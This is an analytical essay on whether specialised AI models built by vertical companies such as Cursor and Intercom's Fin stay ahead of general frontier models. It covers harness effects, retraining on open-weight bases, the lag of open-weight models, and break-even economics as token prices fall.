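A clean way to separate the effect of the model from that of its harness is to test two models, each with and without the harness. The *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* paper, by Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) of the medical software company John Snow Labs, covers three of these four combinations. It uses 915 difficult cases from the DiagnosisArena test, and the figures show the share of correct diagnoses.

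| | Model alone | Model inside the DeepLens workflow |
|---|---|---|
| John Snow Labs' medical model, 7 billion parameters | 24.0% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.4% | Not tested |

The workflow splits a diagnosis into five stages. The small model first extracts the patient's facts into a fixed form, including findings that doctors have ruled out. Later stages may use only the facts in this form about the patient. The software then searches the medical literature and a library of diagnostic hints. Next, the model proposes about four diagnoses and gathers the evidence for and against each. Every piece of evidence must quote a recorded fact word for word, and the software deletes any that doesn't match. Finally, the model picks one of the candidates.

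A 36-point gain with the same weights is very large, and it came after training had already brought the model to an average of 88 percent on standard medical exams. Bayeshi and colleagues credit all of it to workflow design, but the workflow also supplies information. Its search covers more than 200 million scholarly records, and the test cases read like case reports from medical journals, so the search might sometimes find the original report. The hints are supposed not to be specific to any disease, yet those in the paper's worked example name diseases to consider. The paper doesn't include a run with the search and the hints turned off, which would show how much the five stages achieve by themselves.

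The paper's comparison with frontier models is even weaker. Sonnet 4.5 had one attempt and no search. The ranking leaves out GPT-5.2, which the paper calls one of the strongest models in its set. GPT-5.2 appears only in a side test of ten cases it had got wrong and ten it had got right. The DeepLens agent solved eight of the first group and all of the second. At those rates, the agent would score at least 80 percent on the whole test, which is more than it did, so the twenty cases cannot be typical.

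The untested combination, Sonnet 4.5 with the workflow, matters most to a vertical company. If the workflow also raised Sonnet's score by 36 points, the gap between it and the small model would be unchanged. If it raised Sonnet's score by only five, the workflow would mostly be a substitute for general ability. Bayeshi and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

### Changing the models and keeping the system

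*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes how Cursor asked two versions of its swarm, a large team of AI agents, to write the database program SQLite from scratch in the programming language Rust. The agents had the manual but no source code or internet access. In both versions, planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor tested the results with a hidden suite of millions of database queries with known answers.

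Given the same models and time, Cursor's newer agent swarm did better than its old one in every case. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the new swarm's runs passed 73 to 85 percent of the tests after four hours, while the old swarm's passed 11 to 77 percent. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents make incompatible changes to the same code, and the new one produced fewer than 1,000. For the new swarm, Cursor built its own version-control system and added shared design documents, neutral agents to settle conflicts and several kinds of reviewer, none of which required a better model.

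The new swarm eventually passed every test, whichever models it used. The models made a large difference to the bill:

| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

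Workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run, so using a cheap worker model saves a lot of money. In the cheapest run, the Composer workers cost $411, and the Opus planner accounted for about two thirds of the total cost. Cursor concludes that only a few moments in a large job need a frontier model, mainly dividing up the task and making the key design decisions. The choice of planner still mattered, because the workers got through far more tokens under Fable 5 than under Opus, although Fable 5 itself spent fewer on planning.

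SQLite is close to an ideal task for this method. Its 835-page manual specifies most of what the program should do, and its source code is public, so the models have probably seen it in training. The score also stops at 100 percent, so a better model could not have shown any advantage in the final result. No published run used Composer as both planner and worker, so the results don't show whether the job needed a frontier model.

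Workloft, a small company, got a much less encouraging result from its own work. *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) uses records of 20 agent jobs run on Opus 4.8 to calculate the saving if a cheaper Claude model had taken over after the planning. Moving all the later steps would have saved 43 to 62 percent. But 38 percent of those steps looked hard, because the agent discovered new files, reasoned at length or had to change its plan after an error. Under rules that returned such steps to Opus, the saving fell to between 2.5 and 3.6 percent. The study didn't run the cheaper model, which might have handled some of the hard steps. Still, hard steps turned up well after the handover in all 20 jobs, so a company with similar work can't simply use an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for everything else.

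DeepLens started with a weak model, and Cursor started with a swarm that was failing in an obvious way, so these experiments don't show that harnesses matter more than models in general. Mercor's trained model kept most of its gain in a different coding tool, so that improvement was in the weights.

### How expertise gets into the product

A business that uses Fin supplies much of the expertise itself, as written rules. By September 2025, 75 percent of Fin's traffic came with escalation guidelines. Because these differ between businesses, Yarullin's router takes them as input instead of learning them in training. A business can therefore change a rule without the router being retrained.

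Reid prefers this to having an engineer write a separate prompt for each customer. A custom prompt gives quick results, but he thinks it becomes a burden, because changing one part can affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. With separate prompts, the company also can't test one improvement and give it to every customer.

Expertise also goes into the tests. Whenever a customer reports that Fin has made something up, the team adds the case to a set on which it tests each new model. Over time the set becomes a record of the mistakes that real businesses complain about, which a general provider's public benchmarks would not contain. Reid still trusts live trials more than any offline test, and his team cares about differences of a tenth of a point.

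Deciding when not to answer takes particular care. Fin has rules for messages without a question and for topics that a business reserves for its staff, and Apex can ask for clarification. Training can easily make a model too cautious. Intercom trained a version of its summariser only on its cleanest data, conversations in which customers had confirmed that Fin solved the problem. The summaries looked excellent, but Fin answered only 36 percent of conversations instead of 63, because the model had learned to write a summary only when the issue was extremely clear.

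Outcomes can also mislead when customers say nothing. Fin counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer says the answer helped, and as assumed when the customer leaves without complaining or reaching a person (Ribeiro, 2025, *Was that helpful?*). Reid puts confirmed resolutions at about 30 to 40 percent of the assumed ones. After every model change, his team checks that this ratio has held steady, because a rise in assumed resolutions alone could mean that Fin was just getting rid of people.

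Even an explicit "yes" needs interpreting. In one of Ribeiro's examples, Fin offers to connect a customer to a person and asks whether that was what they were looking for, and the customer replies "Yes please". A large model counted this as praise for the answer, while the small one correctly treated it as accepting the offer. Since Fin charges for each resolution, the classification affects the bill of the business using it as well as the training data.

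### Do better general models make these parts obsolete?

The opposing view is that such parts mostly make up for the weaknesses of current models, and that once a model can search, plan and check its own work, they add cost and get in the way. Fin's engineers expected to need a reasoning model for tasks such as refunds, but GPT-4.1 was reliable enough, and Pratik Bothra of Intercom told OpenAI that it let the team "remove a lot of complexity". Yee reports in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* that Cursor cut users' token costs by 7 percent without making the agent worse, through changes including a shorter system prompt and loading tools only when needed.

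A better general model can also improve a vertical product directly. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Hebbia, which sells AI for financial research, switched to Claude Fable 5 and found that the new model used more of the evidence and kept track of every part of a long request. This is an advertisement, since Anthropic sells the model, but a better search system might not have produced the same gains.

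Planning may be moving from the harness into the model as well. In Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, a model decides how to split a security audit of 512 source files among many agents, and the software only starts them, keeps their contexts separate and collects the results. Much of what Cursor built for its swarm does similar planning work. But even a model that plans well would still need a way to stop a thousand agents from overwriting each other's code.

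General providers also build good harnesses. When Reid first showed Claude Code to his colleagues, some laughed and said Cursor already did the same thing. He disagreed, because Claude Code could be left to work on its own in a way that other tools then could not, and Intercom went on to use it across its engineering teams.

Fin has recently moved the other way with its small components. It started with large general models for escalation, feedback and finding the question, then replaced them with small trained ones, mostly for speed, cost and control. The multi-step work that GPT-4.1 had simplified now runs on Apex for Procedures. Price alone also makes search hard to remove. If a business's help pages came to 200,000 tokens, reading them all for one question would cost 50 cents, half of what Fin charges for a resolution. That assumes the $2.50 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for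 GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before any discount for repeated text.

But these small models depend on the general providers more than they appear to. Six of them learned from labels produced by a large general model. The language detector, for example, learned from conversations whose language a large model had identified. Yarullin planned to improve the reranker by having stronger models relabel its data. Better general models are therefore likely to improve Fin's parts before replacing them, and any rival with enough customer conversations to label can use them the same way.

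The parts of the product most at risk are those that correct a model's mistakes, such as the dozens of special cases that Reid says build up in a prompt. A better model may not need them, and further training can also make them unnecessary. Parts are safer if they supply information that even a better model could not work out, such as the fact that a particular Swiss company employs nobody who speaks Dutch. But a business could give the same list of languages to another supplier in an afternoon, so rules of this kind don't protect the vendor from competitors. The tests and the record of outcomes are harder to move to another supplier because the vendor holds them.

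## Does the specialised model's lead survive the next general model?

General models have beaten well-known specialised models before. In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan later gave GPT-4 several of the tests Bloomberg had used, and it outscored BloombergGPT on most of them, sometimes by a wide margin.

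In spring 2023 Google published results for Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further training on medical questions. That November, Microsoft researchers got a better score with GPT-4 without changing its weights. OpenAI later trained o1-ioi specifically for programming contests, but its next general model, o3, did much better at them.

| Test | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about companies' financial reports | BloombergGPT, 43% | GPT-4, 76% |
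| Sentiment of financial news (F1) | BloombergGPT, 0.51 | GPT-4, 0.86 |
| Medical licensing exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% | GPT-4 with special prompting, 90.2% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | o1-ioi, 2,214 | o3, 2,724 |

Contest ratings work like chess ratings, so a player rated 510 points higher should win about 95 percent of the time by the usual formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(-510/400)).

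GPT-4 did lose to BloombergGPT at picking out names in financial documents, by 57 points to 61. A small conventional model trained on labelled documents beat both with 83, much as the small classifiers did in relation extraction.

GPT-4 got its medical result through a prompting method called Medprompt. With a plain prompt, it got 81.7 percent of the questions right, well below Med-PaLM 2. The researchers had it write out its reasoning on practice questions. For each new question, their software found the five most similar practice questions and put them in the prompt with that reasoning. GPT-4 then answered five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. Medprompt needed no extra training on medical data, but it did need a library of medical questions with answers, so specialised data was still valuable even though it was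 in the prompt instead of the weights.

Extra training on programming raised o1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 1,673 to 1,807. A procedure that OpenAI's engineers designed for choosing among many candidate programs added about 400 points more. The general model o3 did not need the procedure because it had learned in training to write a slow, simple program and use it to check its faster one.

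A specialist's lead can be much shorter. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's coding model, to 5 February 2026 and the general GPT-5.4 to 5 March. GPT-5.4 scored nearly five points higher than Codex on Cursor's own benchmark, but two points lower on Terminal-Bench, according to OpenAI's own figures.

### What the bitter lesson predicts

Tunguz supports his prediction that specialised gains will fade by citing Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and methods that could use ever more computing power overtook theirs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

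The lesson applies to o1-ioi's selection procedure, which relied on human knowledge about contests and which o3 replaced through more training. It is a much weaker argument against training a model for one field. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is one of Sutton's examples of the winning approach. It could only play chess, and it won by searching an enormous number of positions. Sutton's advice is about how to build a system, not how many jobs it should do, so a company that trains a model on millions of attempts at its own task is following it.

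Sutton's bitter lesson counts against a vertical company that trains for the same task as the general providers but has far less computing power. Coding is one such task, since OpenAI and Anthropic also train on it. But Sutton's argument depends on computing power getting cheaper over the long run, and he gave no timetable, so a company could still make good money from a lead that lasts two years.

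### Rerunning the recipe

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, so the model could not benefit from improvements in other companies' models. Most specialised models today start from an open-weight model, and their makers can start again from a better one when it appears. They can reuse their data, tests and training software, and they get the new model's general improvements for the cost of another training run.

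Whether this keeps a specialist ahead depends on how fast the frontier moves on the task. Let g be the points that frontier models gain each month, L the number of months by which open-weight models trail, R the months the company needs to train and release its model, and B the points that its training adds. If the base does as well as frontier models did L months earlier, the specialist's lead t months after release is

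lead(t) = B - g(L + R + t)

and it lasts for B/g - L - R months.

Suppose frontier models gain 3 points a month, the base model trails them by four months, and training takes two. A company whose training adds 25 points starts with a 7-point lead and loses it in a little over two months. On a nearly saturated task, frontier models might gain only 0.3 points a month. Training that adds just 4 points would then give a lead of 2.2 points at release, but that lead would last more than seven months. If frontier models gain nothing at all, the lag doesn't reduce the lead, which lasts until a rival trains a similar model.

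The formula treats B as fixed, which favours the specialist. Where general providers train on the same kind of work, the next base model and the next frontier model will both already have some of the skills that the company's training used to add.

### How far open weights trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the closed frontier by an average of about four months on its general index, the broadest measure. That lag equals 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate had put the lag at about three months.

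Open-weight models can take longer to catch up on individual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and one of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which Epoch's researchers reported in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. These figures cover different skills, so they don't establish that the gap is widening, but they do mean that a company should measure the lag on its own task.

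Measuring the gap in months can also make it look smaller than it is to a customer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But customers could already buy Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

The index scores are uncertain too. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. The range for GPT-5.5, released three days later, is 155.4 to 165.8, so the two overlap. The average over several months is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

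### What happened when Cursor and Fin retrained

Cursor's record is the best public test of the reply, because the company released four Composer models in under seven months. The first came out on 29 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026, Composer 2 in March and Composer 2.5 in May.

Cursor narrowed the gap quickly by retraining. On CursorBench, Composer 1.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 points, Composer 2 trailed GPT-5.4 by less than three, and Composer 2.5 trailed Opus 4.7 at its highest setting by less than two. Cursor has not released a new Composer since. By July, Composer 2.5 was nearly ten points behind Fable 5, and by November it was 30 behind Opus 5.5 on a harder version of the test. Scores on different versions aren't strictly comparable, but it is clear enough that the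 gap widened.

Better base models explain only part of the improvement in Cursor's models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Kimi K2.5, the base for Composer 2, a score of 36.0 on Cursor's tasks before Cursor's training, lower than Composer 1 at 38.0 and Composer 1.5 at 44.2. The benefit of the new base appeared only after Cursor had trained it. Composer 2.5, built on the same base, then scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 on a harder version of the test. More and better training can therefore keep a specialist improving for a while without a new base.

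Cursor could move quickly when a good base model appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Composer 2, which was built on it, came out just over seven weeks later. VentureBeat calculated that Composer 2 was also about 86 percent cheaper than Composer 1.5, which had cost $3.50 per million input tokens and $17.50 per million output tokens.

But Cursor has not used every better base model. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 a month before Composer 2.5 came out, and Composer 2.5 still used K2.5. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that after a day of tests K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 has 2.7 times as many parameters as K2.5, so serving it takes about 2.7 times as much memory at the same precision. If the best open-weight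 models keep growing like this, a company that builds on them will have to choose between using the most capable base and keeping its own model cheap to serve.

Fin has also rerun its recipe to produce Apex 2.0, which had 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. If Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1 percent of conversations, and confirmed resolutions are 30 to 40 percent as common as assumed ones, that gain is about 1.5 to 1.8 more resolved conversations per hundred. If assumed resolutions rose in the same proportion, the total gain is more than six per hundred. Even the smaller figure is close to Apex 1.0's two-percentage-point lead over the best frontier model in Fin's comparison.

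The recipe worked a second time, which is encouraging for Fin. Fin also reports 46 percent fewer hallucinations in the new version of Apex Flash, its lighter model for phone calls. But Fin hasn't separated the effect of the new base model from that of the new data, which makes it hard to tell how long the lead will last. Frontier models probably share any gain that came from the base model, but a rival would have to collect similar data to match a gain that came from the data.

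### Who supplies the bases

The reply depends on developers continuing to release strong models for free. Most of the developers doing so now are Chinese, including all three whose models Cursor considered for Composer 2. In *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, Tunguz (2026) calculated in March that Chinese open models were about five times as fresh as American ones and received updates three times as often.

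American models would be a weaker fallback. In Epoch AI's data from May, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6. That gap is wider than the average one between open and closed models. Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, compared with Kimi's trillion.

Developers can stop releasing model weights at any time. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. If releases stopped, a company could keep running its product on a model it had already downloaded, but it would lose the next base model to build on, and with it the main reason to expect its lead to survive.

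Licences can also restrict use. Epoch classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as open for restricted use. Its licence lets companies build products on the model, but a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. A company that ignores such a term while it is small may become subject to it as it grows.

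China could limit what its laboratories publish, and the United States could bar public agencies or their contractors from using software derived from Chinese models. A cautious bank might avoid such software even without a law, although a model running on American servers sends nothing to its original developer. Governments also have a safety reason to restrict open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them once people have copied them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

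### Cursor's late disclosure

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own model and did not mention Kimi. Its co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code. That could be true only of Cursor's share of the training, because Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a general model.

Composer 2's Kimi base became public within two days, though accounts differ on how. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor, which had permission to use Kimi through Fireworks AI. Sanger called the failure to name Kimi "a miss" and promised to name the base next time, which Cursor did with Composer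 2.5.

Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. This reasonably supports the claim that Composer 2 was largely Cursor's work, although the base still saved Cursor a lot of time.

Cursor never said why it kept quiet about its base model, but The Decoder guesses that it wanted to avoid admitting it couldn't build a frontier model of its own. Buyers can't judge how exposed a vendor is to a licence change or a political ban unless they know whose model its product is built on. Fin still hasn't named the base model for either version of Apex.

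### When the task gets harder

A specialised model can also fall behind without getting any worse, because its users start giving it harder work. On the success curve with a ceiling of 76 percent, a model with an ability of 4 succeeds 74.6 percent of the time, so a more able general model would do little better. If users move on to work that is four units harder, the same model succeeds 38 percent of the time. Two more units of ability would then raise the success rate by 29 points, compared with 1.2 points on the old work.

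In coding, CursorBench's tasks more than doubled in size between its first and third versions as developers gave AI bigger jobs. When Cursor made the test harder again, Composer 2's score fell from 61.3 to 52.2 percent, although the model had not changed.

The requests are also vague. The median task description in CursorBench is 390 characters long, against 1,185 or more in public benchmarks. In one example, an engineer complains in a couple of lines that a job reports failure even after its later attempts have succeeded, and asks the model to fix it using the logs. The logs are full of unrelated warnings, and the cause is a fault in a separate tool that translates the code into an older form of the language. A model that writes good code but stops searching too early would fail this task.

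Training tasks also become too easy. By the time Cursor trained Grok 4.5, the company had to design many of them so that even frontier models failed them.

Some jobs change little as general models improve. Customers will still ask when a parcel will arrive, and a fund that filters news for relevance will still need the filter next year. A specialised model could stay good enough for these jobs for a long time. But a vendor may raise the threshold by taking on harder work. Fin now sells the handling of requests with several steps, and its model for those faces more competition from frontier models than a model that answers questions from help pages.

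### Cursor builds a general model

After Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter argued in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that Cursor needed a model that could solve developers' problems quickly and cheaply, not a generalist. But in April, Cursor had announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, to speed up its model training. When it released Composer 2.5, it announced that the two were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total computing power.

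On 8 July they released Grok 4.5, which Cursor described as its first model built for more than software engineering. Musk called it an "Opus-class model", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Opus line, and a chart published with the launch showed it beating Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 was already on sale. Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens, four times the standard price of Composer 2.5, and $6 per million output tokens, 2.4 times the standard price.

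It is unclear whether Grok 4.5 is the model Cursor announced in May. In December, Cursor's Composer page still described the larger model as in training, but that text may be out of date.

Later versions are broader. Cursor tested Grok 4.7 on legal work, electrical engineering and medicine as well as code. Grok scored 19.6 percent on a legal benchmark, against 6.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, and 64 percent on an electrical engineering benchmark, against Fable's 56.4. But it scored 37.6 percent, against Fable's 57.9, on long command-line tasks, which are much closer to Cursor's original business.

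Cursor said it joined SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August, because access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run. It said the wider training mix in Grok 4.5 was meant to make the model proficient in many domains.

This counts against the argument that specialised models can keep up with general ones. Cursor had one of the best specialised models, a lot of private data and a team that had shown it could retrain quickly. Yet within months of getting enough computing power to build a larger, broader model, it built one. In July it promised more models of Composer's size, but none had appeared by early December.

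The change of partner makes the evidence harder to interpret. SpaceXAI already had its own general models, Grok, and wanted them to compete with Claude and GPT, so it had reasons to favour a broad model that were largely unrelated to Composer's limits. Cursor's researchers may also have had too little time to work on both. The decision would be stronger evidence if Cursor had made it while still independent.

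Grok 4.5 combined scale with Cursor's private data. Cursor also used earlier models to build new training problems, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Vertical companies are supposed to have assets like these, and Cursor found them useful in a general model as well. A vertical company without SpaceX's chips could not do the same, and a Composer-style model may still be the best one available to it.

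Cursor's product, now called Grok Build, also continues to offer other companies' models. Its terminal version recently added models from Anthropic and Google, along with several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The company has a large general model of its own but still expects some customers to want a rival's.

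## When does a specialised model repay the cost of building it?

A company's own model may cost less per task than a rented one, succeed at more tasks, or both. But the company has to pay for staff, data, training runs and reserved hardware, and most of that spending is the same whether the model handles a thousand tasks or a million. A model that outperforms rented models for only a few months has to earn back its cost in those months, unless it is also cheaper to run.

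Suppose a company does N tasks a year and each success is worth v. The general model costs c_g per task and succeeds at a rate p_g. The specialised model costs c_s and succeeds at a rate p_s. The company earns N(v × p_g - c_g) with the general model and N(v × p_s - c_s) - F with its own, where F is the yearly fixed cost. The two amounts are equal when

N = F / [(c_g - c_s) + v(p_s - p_g)]

Above that volume, the company does better with its own model. If the part in square brackets is zero or negative, no volume will repay the cost of building it.

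For example, suppose a customer-service company would spend $2 million a year on its own model. A rented model costs $0.20 per conversation, and its own would cost $0.04. Its own model would also resolve two more of every 100 conversations, and the company charges $0.99 per resolution. The company would therefore gain $0.16 in savings and $0.0198 in revenue per conversation, so it would break even at 11.1 million conversations a year, or about 30,000 a day.

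| Change to the example | Gain per conversation | Break-even conversations a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.180 | 11.1 million |
| The specialised model is cheaper but no better | $0.160 | 12.5 million |
| The company must rebuild its model twice a year, which doubles F | $0.180 | 22.2 million |
| The general model's price halves | $0.080 | 25.1 million |
| The general model's price halves and the specialised model is no better | $0.060 | 33.3 million |
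| The general model costs as little as the specialised one | $0.020 | 101 million |

In this example, nearly nine tenths of the gain comes from lower running costs, because two extra sales per hundred conversations, at $0.99 each, add only two cents per conversation. But if each success were worth $50, as a correctly handled insurance claim might be, the same two-point improvement would add a dollar per task, and the company would break even at 1.7 million tasks.

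### What Fin saved

The clearest published saving comes from Fin's summariser. By Reid's rough estimate, it cost $250,000 a month, or $3 million a year, to run on GPT-4.1, and Fin saved nearly all of that by switching to a tuned Qwen model. Token prices are consistent with this estimate. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts GPT-4.1's price at $2 per million tokens, so the summariser's 5,000 tokens of instructions cost one cent per call, and $250,000 would cover 25 million calls a month. Reid told Chain of Thought that Fin resolved more than a million conversations a week, which implies fewer than six calls per resolved conversation. That is plausible because the prompt also had to handle greetings and thanks.

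If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, $3 million pays for 12 of them for a year, probably more than one summariser needs. Developing the skills to build it costs more. Intercom's AI group grew from 10 people to 55 in about two and a half years and planned to double again, though many of them work on other parts of the product. Reid said that designing the training rewards was the smaller part of the work and most of the investment went into running models at scale on Amazon's servers. A second specialised model should cost less than the first because the company already has the people and the software.

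Apex almost certainly cost far more to build than the summariser. If its reported two-point lead holds across two million conversations a week, the lead would bring in about $2.1 million a year at $0.99 per resolution, less than the summariser saved. The lead could be worth more if it wins customers from rivals. Apex may also be cheaper to run than Claude, but Fin has not published its running cost.

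Fin's early pricing shows that a higher resolution rate can also make each resolution profitable. Fin charged $0.99 per resolution, but each one cost about $1.50 because Fin was running GPT-4 on dedicated capacity. According to Fin, Reid was betting that inference would get cheaper and that Fin would resolve more conversations. The second bet mattered because Fin pays for every conversation but earns money only from those it resolves. If Fin resolved 30 percent of conversations, a cost of $1.50 per resolution means $0.45 per conversation. At a resolution rate of 67 percent, the same $0.45 comes to $0.67 per resolution, which would have turned a loss of $0.51 into a profit of $0.32 even if model prices had never fallen.

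Fin reached 67 percent while it still rented its main model. A young company may therefore gain more from better search and instructions than from training a model, and it can put off most of the fixed cost until it has enough volume to repay it.

### Falling prices

The price of general models is the least predictable number in the formula. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, calculates that the price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, roughly halving every year. This compares OpenAI's best model of 2020 with its budget model of 2026. Its flagship in April 2026, GPT-5.5, cost $5, so the flagship price fell twelvefold.

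Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, which was eleven weeks older. In OpenAI's own results, Luna beat GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. It lost on most of the other tests, and scored 41 percent to GPT-5.5's 82 on a test of recall from very long texts.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found an even steeper fall in price at constant ability. The cheapest model about as able as GPT-4 cost a thousandth as much after two years. But the average price developers paid per token stayed about the same, because they moved to better models. Closed models tend to keep their launch price, so a company has to switch models to benefit from the fall.

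Falling prices for general models are a problem for the saturation argument. If a task needs only a fixed level of ability, better general models can't take away the specialist's lead in quality, but cheaper ones that can do the job keep arriving. The formula should therefore set c_g to the price of the cheapest general model that does the task acceptably, and on a saturated task that price could fall quickly. On a task that still rewards more ability, buyers keep paying for better models, so the specialist keeps its cost advantage but is more likely to lose on quality.

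The next table continues the invented example, with the general model's price halving every year and the two-point lead unchanged:

| Year | General model's cost per conversation | Break-even if the specialised model still costs $0.04 | Break-even if its cost also halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | 11.1 million | 11.1 million |
| 2 | $0.10 | 25.1 million | 20.0 million |
| 3 | $0.05 | 67.1 million | 33.4 million |
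| 4 | $0.025 | 417 million | 50.3 million |

Even if the company's running costs fall as fast as the provider's prices, it needs more volume every year to break even, because the saving per conversation shrinks in dollars while salaries do not. A company that expects prices to fall like this should want its money back within about a year. The calculation also assumes that the provider charges everyone similar prices, which may not hold if the provider sells its own product for less than its customers pay for the model.

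### Small models and idle chips

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small models should handle most of the repetitive steps in an agent's work. They estimate that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and arithmetic as serving one with 7 billion. The difference in price may not be the same. The estimate also fits best when the large model uses all its parameters for every token. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs a little over a fifth as much arithmetic per token.

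Belcak and colleagues concede that a company may struggle to keep the chips that run a specialised model busy, and that cost comparisons often leave out the pay of the engineers who maintain those chips. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether large providers' economies of scale outweigh the savings from small models.

A small specialised model can cost more to run than a frontier model if its chip is often idle. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, running on one Nvidia B300 chip, generated 445 tokens a second for one user and 2,346 a second for sixteen. If the chip rents for $6 an hour (an assumed price), a million tokens cost $3.75 with one user and $0.71 with sixteen. If the single user works only eight hours a day but the company rents the chip around the clock,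 the cost rises to $11.24, nearly twice the $6 that OpenAI charges per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, a far more capable model. A company might achieve higher speeds than these, because the researchers used standard serving software without tuning it and, as designers of chips for small models, have a reason to make ordinary chips look wasteful.

A general provider keeps its chips busy by combining requests from thousands of customers, but a company that trains its own model usually has only its own traffic. It can use its chips more fully by training with LoRA, which leaves the base model unchanged and adds a small set of new weights, so that several specialised models can share one copy of the base. Intercom started with LoRA but now mostly trains all the weights. *Efficient Multi-Model Orchestration for Self-Hosted Large Language Models* (Vangala and Malik, 2025) proposes shutting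 a model down when nobody is using it, though the next user then has to wait while the model loads.

Lower token prices also don't guarantee a lower cost per task. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a programming benchmark, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when it reasoned before answering, so it cost $0.83 per run against Sol's $0.61 despite its lower token prices. With reasoning turned off, it cost $0.18. The c in the formula is therefore the cost of a finished task, which a company can learn only by running the model on its own work.

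### One model for 200 applications

T-Tech, a company whose internal AI traffic is mostly in Russian, found that running many models was expensive. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* that rules about where data may be stored forced the company to use its own hardware, which more than 200 internal applications shared. Each team chose its own model, and old models stayed in use as new ones arrived every quarter, so a fixed number of chips was split between more and more models.

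T-Tech replaced many of them with one version of Qwen3-32B, trained further to follow instructions, use software tools and handle the company's usual mix of requests. When the researchers trained for all three goals at once, progress on one tended to undo progress on another, so they trained three copies separately by reinforcement learning and merged the weights.

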